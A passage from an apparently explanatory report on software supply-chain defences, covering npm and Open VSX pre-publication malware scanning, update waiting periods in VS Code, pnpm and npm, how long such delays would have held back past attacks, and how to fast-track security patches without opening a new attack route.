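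npm's scan usually takes about five minutes, and npm can publish a package, hold it for a person to review or block it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) also requires makers of tools that resemble malware, such as security-testing software, to declare this and explain the legitimate use.

The volume of npm releases limits how cautious the scanner can be. People publish more than 30,000 packages each day, according to GitHub, and hundreds contain malicious code. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of packages, it would hold up about 300 legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* supports the earlier scan but notes that GitHub's existing technology left hundreds of malicious packages online each day. Scanning earlier protects the first users only from malware that the scanner recognises.

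Open VSX tested its checks in February 2026 without blocking anything, and planned to enforce them from March. According to *Open VSX bug let malicious VS Code extensions bypass pre-publish security checks*, an attacker could overload the system so that scans failed to start, and Open VSX then treated the extension as if no scan were required. Eclipse fixed this flaw in version 0.32.0. A release check should stop publication when it fails to run.

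### Waiting before an update

A waiting period gives other people time to find a malicious release before it reaches users. VS Code introduced a two-hour wait for automatic extension updates on June 3, 2026, 16 days after the Nx Console attack. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reports that the wait exempts trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, whose accounts would be especially valuable to an attacker. Users can also skip the wait by updating manually.

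pnpm 11 has a longer delay, refusing versions less than 24 hours old by default, according to Robert, while npm users have to turn on the delay themselves. In mid-2026, a Cursor user was still asking Cursor to add VS Code's adjustable delay, in the forum post *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*.

The nine attacks with known discovery times give a rough idea of how long is enough:

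| Waiting period | Attacks it would probably have outlasted |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Nx Console and TanStack |
| 24 hours | Also Nx, Cline and the Claude Code extension |
| 3 days | Also Amazon Q |
| 7 days | No others |

The result for the Claude Code extension assumes that the editor would have counted the altered file as new. If the attacker replaced a file under an existing version number, the waiting period might already have passed. The result for Amazon Q also depends on AWS having withdrawn the bad version. If AWS had only published a newer version, the bad one would have finished its waiting period first.

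Even a week's delay would not have stopped the event-stream, SolarWinds or xz attacks. InfoQ cites research in which a seven-day delay would have stopped eight of ten attacks, compared with six of these nine. Such counts depend heavily on which attacks researchers include, and attackers can adapt. InfoQ also reports that someone bought more than 30 WordPress plugins, added a backdoor and waited eight months to activate it.

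Automated scanners can find malware even if everyone waits to install new releases. They flagged the Nx and TanStack packages without needing reports from victims, and an email was enough to alert Nx's maintainer. But Freund discovered the xz backdoor by running it, so if everyone waited longer, it might take longer to discover attacks that scanners miss.

### Delaying updates without delaying patches

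The same delay also holds back urgent fixes. Attackers can begin exploiting a newly disclosed flaw within days and sometimes hours, according to Help Net Security. Yet 45% of the IT service providers that the EU's cybersecurity agency surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Such companies could become less safe if they waited even longer to avoid malicious updates.

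Pinning creates a similar conflict. GitHub applied its safer checkout rules to older versions of the step too. Workflows that refer to the step by a movable tag can receive the change automatically, but those pinned to an exact commit keep the old behaviour until somebody updates the pin.

The usual answer is to treat security fixes separately. Dependabot exempts them from its three-day wait. npm warns users when their waiting period blocks a fix and lets them exempt particular packages from it. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a fast route for verified urgent patches.

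An attacker who controls a project could label a malicious release a security fix to get it onto that route. A company can guard against this by requiring an advisory from someone other than the project's publishing account, and by comparing the new version with the old one before installing it. Security fixes are often small, which makes the comparison quicker than for an ordinary release.
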